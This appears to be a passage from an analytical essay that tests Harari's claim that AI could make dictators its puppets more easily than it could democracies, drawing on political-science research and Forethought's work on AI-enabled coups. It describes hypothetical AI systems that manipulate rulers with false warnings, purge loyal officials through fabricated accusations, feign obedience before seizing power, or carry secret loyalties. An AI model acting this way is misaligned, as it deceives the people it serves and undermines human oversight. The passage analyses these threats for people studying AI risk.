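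Other differences make the AI more dangerous. Sejanus could not read a letter that Antonia's slave carried to Capri by hand. If one AI system sorted the ruler's messages, monitored his relatives' phones and summarised every ministry's reports, a warning would probably have to pass through it. Several ministries might seem to confirm one another when they all relied on the same model. The system could also repeat the trick Sejanus played on Agrippina on thousands of people at once, sending each a different false warning and then reporting truthfully how they behaved. Tiberius was at least as cunning as Sejanus, but an AI adviser might be able to predict a ruler's contradictory letters and work out their purpose.

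An AI would also be harder to replace than Sejanus. He was one man, and the guardsmen who had obeyed him accepted Macro within a morning. An AI can run on many machines, and a government that has come to depend on it may have no substitute ready. To switch it off safely, the ruler would need engineers who understood it and would obey him, whom Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier call "digital praetorians".

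## Are autocracies easier to capture than democracies?

Harari's warning about dictators depends on autocracies being easier for an AI to capture than democracies. He told Gardels that when one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. He told Spotmedia that an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and voluntary organisations. In an autocracy, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

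Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has a 30 per cent chance of manipulating any given decision-maker. Its chance of capturing a government run by one ruler is then 30 per cent. If five bodies share power and the AI must manipulate all of them, its chance is 0.24 per cent (0.3 to the fifth power). If it must manipulate any three of the five, its chance is about 16 per cent.

These figures treat the five bodies as independent, so that fooling one makes it no easier to fool the next. But if the president's staff, Congress, the courts, the states and the newspapers all use the same AI to summarise evidence and draft documents, whatever misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest. If either all five are fooled or none is, the chance of capture goes back up to 30 per cent, the same as for a single ruler. If there is an even chance that they are linked in this way, and they are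 otherwise independent, the figure for three out of five is about 23 per cent.

The result also depends on how persuasive the AI is and how many of the bodies it needs:

| Whom the AI must manipulate | If it has a 30% chance with each | If it has a 60% chance with each |
|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | 30% | 60% |
| All five bodies | 0.24% | 7.8% |
| At least three of the five | 16% | 68% |
| Any one of the five | 83% | 99% |

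Requiring a majority protects a country only while each body is more likely to resist the AI than to give in. If the AI succeeds against each body more than half the time, three bodies out of five are easier to capture than one ruler. This is a problem for Harari's claim, made to Spotmedia, that even a "super-Machiavellian" AI would find it difficult to amass power in the United States. The bottom row matters when one official can do great damage alone. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress or the courts, so the other bodies offer little protection against that decision.

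The figures also don't account for time, which favours democracies because bodies that have not been fooled can notice when others are being fooled. For example, a newspaper can expose a manipulated president, and voters can remove that president from office.

### Both sides of the dilemma

The ruler in Harari's dilemma risks being controlled either by the AI or by the people who oversee it. Harari is right that the danger to dictators comes mostly from inside their regimes. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. A dictator therefore has good reason to want an AI system that monitors his ministers.

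*Nexus* uses a thought experiment to show how a dictator could become an AI's puppet, according to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki. A Surveillance and Security Algorithm wakes a dictator to warn him that his defence minister is about to launch a coup. He may be killed if he ignores the warning, but acting on it means accepting the machine's authority over a matter of life and death.

Rulers have always acted on warnings from their police chiefs, so acting on one warning from an algorithm does not make a dictator its puppet. It matters more whether he can find out afterwards which warnings were false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one defence minister in 200 is plotting a coup, and that the algorithm flags 95 per cent of plotters and 2 per cent of loyal ministers. Out of 10,000 ministers, it will flag about 48 of the 50 plotters and 199 loyal ministers. About four in five warnings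 are false, but the dictator may act on all of them because ignoring a true one could get him killed.

The dictator will not discover the algorithm's false accusations either, because an imprisoned minister will not launch a coup whether or not he was planning one. Every arrest therefore seems to prove the algorithm right. An AI could remove loyal members from a government this way even if it had no ambitions of its own, and an AI that wanted power could choose whom to accuse.

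The obvious safeguard is a team of inspectors, but according to the same summary, Harari replies that they would need independence, expertise and authority, all of which limit the ruler. This reply is hasty, because autocrats supervise many dangerous things without losing power. China's Cyberspace Administration can inspect a company's algorithm, and this gives it no power over Xi Jinping. A dictator could likewise appoint inspectors who report only to him and whom he can dismiss at any time.

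Such inspectors would catch many faults as long as the dictator listened to them. But if the AI convinced him that they were traitors, he would dismiss them. Only inspectors he could not dismiss would help then, and they would limit his power. So the dilemma applies to safeguards that must work against the ruler's wishes, but not to all supervision of AI.

An autocrat might try the old method of setting rivals against each other, using two AI systems built by two teams of engineers. As with the five bodies, this works only if the two systems don't share faults. Harari also sees a cultural obstacle. Totalitarian regimes are used to treating the leader or the party as infallible and may easily come to see a machine the same way, whereas democracies assume that everyone makes mistakes and build in checks.

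### Loyal machines and digital praetorians

Autocrats have a strong reason to take these risks. They face a loyalty-competence trade-off, in which able subordinates could overthrow them and loyal ones govern badly. Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) that AI seems to offer a way out, because a ruler can use it to watch able subordinates more closely or to replace them.

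China tried the first with a system called Zero Trust, which cross-referenced more than 150 government databases to find corrupt officials. It flagged 8,700 of them for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky suspects that it worked too well for local governments to tolerate. In 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, they began to roll it back. The South China Morning Post reported that year that the system was being tested in only about thirty counties and cities. Even with a trial that limited, the officials' success in getting it rolled back is hard to reconcile with the idea that a centralised network does what the centre's algorithm recommends.

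In 2025 Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to hand half of the federal government's work to autonomous AI agents within two years. How far this would expose the country's rulers to capture depends on which work the agents take over. An agent that vets army officers has far more influence over a ruler than one that renews driving licences.

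Replacing officials would also remove a source of resistance. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes bureaucrats who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as quiet defenders of democracy, whom autocrats could use AI to root out. But these officials could also protect the ruler by sabotaging orders that an AI had persuaded him to give.

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that AI would free the ruler from depending on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for him to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the guard that was auctioning off the Roman empire by the end of the second century. Their example is Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, when Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future revolt, software would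 sort the intercepted messages and camera footage before anyone saw them. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the alerts by a few hours without anyone in the palace knowing why.

Russia already makes concessions to keep its engineers. When IT specialists began to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. It needs only a few engineers to run any one system, but it has to keep them all because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

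Most autocracies will have to rent advanced AI from abroad. The Emirates' plans, for example, rely on a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The American government can cut off such services. In June 2026 it issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from the two most advanced models of Anthropic, another American company. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

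Rulers have hired foreign guards for centuries, partly because foreigners have no local following to help them seize the throne. Gunitsky mentions the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard and the foreign battalion for which Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars in 2011. A foreign AI supplier is also unlikely to want the throne, but its government may want a say in how the ruler uses the AI.

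In all these cases people capture the ruler, whereas in Harari's argument the AI does. A ruler can bribe engineers, threaten them or hold their families hostage, but can't do the same to an AI. The two dangers also partly exclude each other, because engineers who can secretly make the system report what they like control the system and, through it, the ruler. The AI becomes the greater danger as it takes over its own maintenance and the engineers lose the ability to steer it. Gunitsky does not expect that to happen in the foreseeable future, but he says a prominent AI researcher he spoke to in the summer of 2026 was convinced it would happen soon.

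### What AI does for autocrats

Harari imagines a clever AI that deliberately deceives a ruler and makes him its puppet. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) describe how a ruler can go wrong without being deceived. A machine-learning system learns from data, and in an autocracy the government's earlier decisions have shaped that data. If officials believe one district is disloyal and send more police there, the police find more offences, and the system learns to rate the district as dangerous and recommends sending even more police. In a democracy, journalists, courts and voters have some chance of breaking this loop, but an autocrat has silenced most of the people who could tell him he is wrong. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes the three scholars as saying that AI can therefore "seriously undermine autocratic regimes" by reinforcing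 their own fantasies.

During the pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to travel, and a red one could confine them to their homes. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, when customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to recover their savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. A leader in Beijing who looked only at the codes would have mistaken a banking scandal for a health problem.

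Better software would not fix this, because officials and suppliers both have reasons to distort its results. Officials hide incidents when the central government demands stability and invent threats when it demands vigilance. Suppliers exaggerate how reliable their surveillance systems are. Like chatbot filters, these systems trade off false alarms against missed targets, but false alarms in surveillance anger innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China swings between too much suspicion and too little, and cite the sudden end of its covid restrictions in December 2022 as an example.

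Someone also has to arrest the opponents that surveillance detects, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey. As Lian (2026) puts it in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing". Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that Iran's cameras did not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The regime survived because it used live ammunition and brought in foreign militias. An AI that had captured Iran's leadership would have needed the same gunmen to stay in power.

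AI can still help autocrats. The best evidence comes from *Autocratic AI dystopias* (2021), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese police forces' purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. They found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and that it reduced unrest. To test whether the technology caused the reduction, they used the fact that people protest more in good weather. Good weather increased unrest less in places whose police had already bought more AI. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including products for ordinary customers, so repression helped to finance innovation.

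Russian officials report similar successes. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee said that the committee's software could search terabytes of video quickly and had identified hundreds of suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI does this sort of task well. A system can recognise someone whose photograph is on file much more reliably than it can predict which of a million citizens will become a dissident.

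The wider record is less clear. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests even as surveillance has grown. The economists could still be right, since there might have been even more protests without the cameras.

The Chinese results do not refute Harari either, because they concern crowds, and in Svolik's figures insiders remove far more dictators than crowds do. AI could make a regime safer from its people and still make its dictator easier to deceive.

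### Does a one-party state have a single point of failure?

Harari's comparison assumes that a whole autocracy follows one person. China is the most important test of this assumption, and its leadership has moved closer to his description. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes the purge of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Xi appointed six other members in 2022, and by January 2026 five of them were gone. The two who remained were Xi, who is not a soldier by profession, and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls the purges a return to the court politics of Mao's time.

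Lim connects the purges with the army's growing interest in AI. He thinks Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes AI will make up for their shortcomings. If he is right, Xi already has the motive that Harari attributes to his imaginary dictator.

The army's official position is still that humans make the final decisions. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from its newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, for statements that the final decision belongs to a human commander. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. He stresses that nothing appears in the paper without official approval, so the counts reflect the army's official position, not what officers believe or do. But requiring a human decision would not prevent capture if Xi were the only person with real authority and the AI had persuaded him.

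Power in China is much less concentrated below the top. Carrozza and colleagues describe a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres, police stations and informers on which the party's control depends. These people can frustrate an order they dislike, as local governments did with Zero Trust. They are much less likely to stop an order because an AI inspired it. They would usually have no way of knowing, and they are used to carrying out Xi's orders whatever the reason. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials seized grain from starving villages to meet targets based on the inflated harvests they had reported.

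An AI that captured a Chinese leader would therefore gain roughly the power that Xi has now, which is enormous but limited. It could purge generals or start a war more easily than it could get honest figures from officials in Henan.

### Seizing power in a democracy

The United States has more institutions to win over, but this protects it only if a would-be ruler needs their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove that need. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to take part in a coup. Once AI systems and robots can do these jobs better than the best humans, a leader could replace those people with machines loyal to one person.

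In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. Courts and Congress can still object, but they have nobody to enforce their decisions. The leader does not have to manipulate the five bodies, because four of them can no longer stop him.

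Forethought also describes secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until the army was using systems that had it. A third route is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack the army's machines.

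In these cases, as with the digital praetorians, the captors are people. Solving the alignment problem would not stop them, because a plotter wants an AI that reliably obeys one person. If the AI only pretended to obey, Forethought adds, the coup might succeed and the AI might then take power from the coup's leader. The leader would then be a puppet like the one Harari describes, but in a country that had recently been a democracy.

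Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that machines could replace officials so completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without humans. Forethought's argument could still hold despite this objection, because a plotter does not have to automate the tax office, and coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

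Democracies can also weaken more gradually. Carrozza and colleagues conclude that AI helps most where a government is already becoming autocratic. China took decades to build its system of control, but such a government can now buy important parts of one ready-made.

Dividing a system among many organisations does not always make it easier to control. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between regimes, but found them in both democracies and autocracies. Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility among so many agencies and companies that it was hard to hold any of them to account. Six cases,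 chosen partly because public documents about them existed, cannot show how common these problems are, but they are evidence against the assumption that every distributed network corrects itself.

Forethought's proposals would help democracies keep their institutions independent. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers train systems to obey the law and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. An autocrat could buy from several suppliers to protect himself, but a limit on how much military AI one person can direct would apply to him too.
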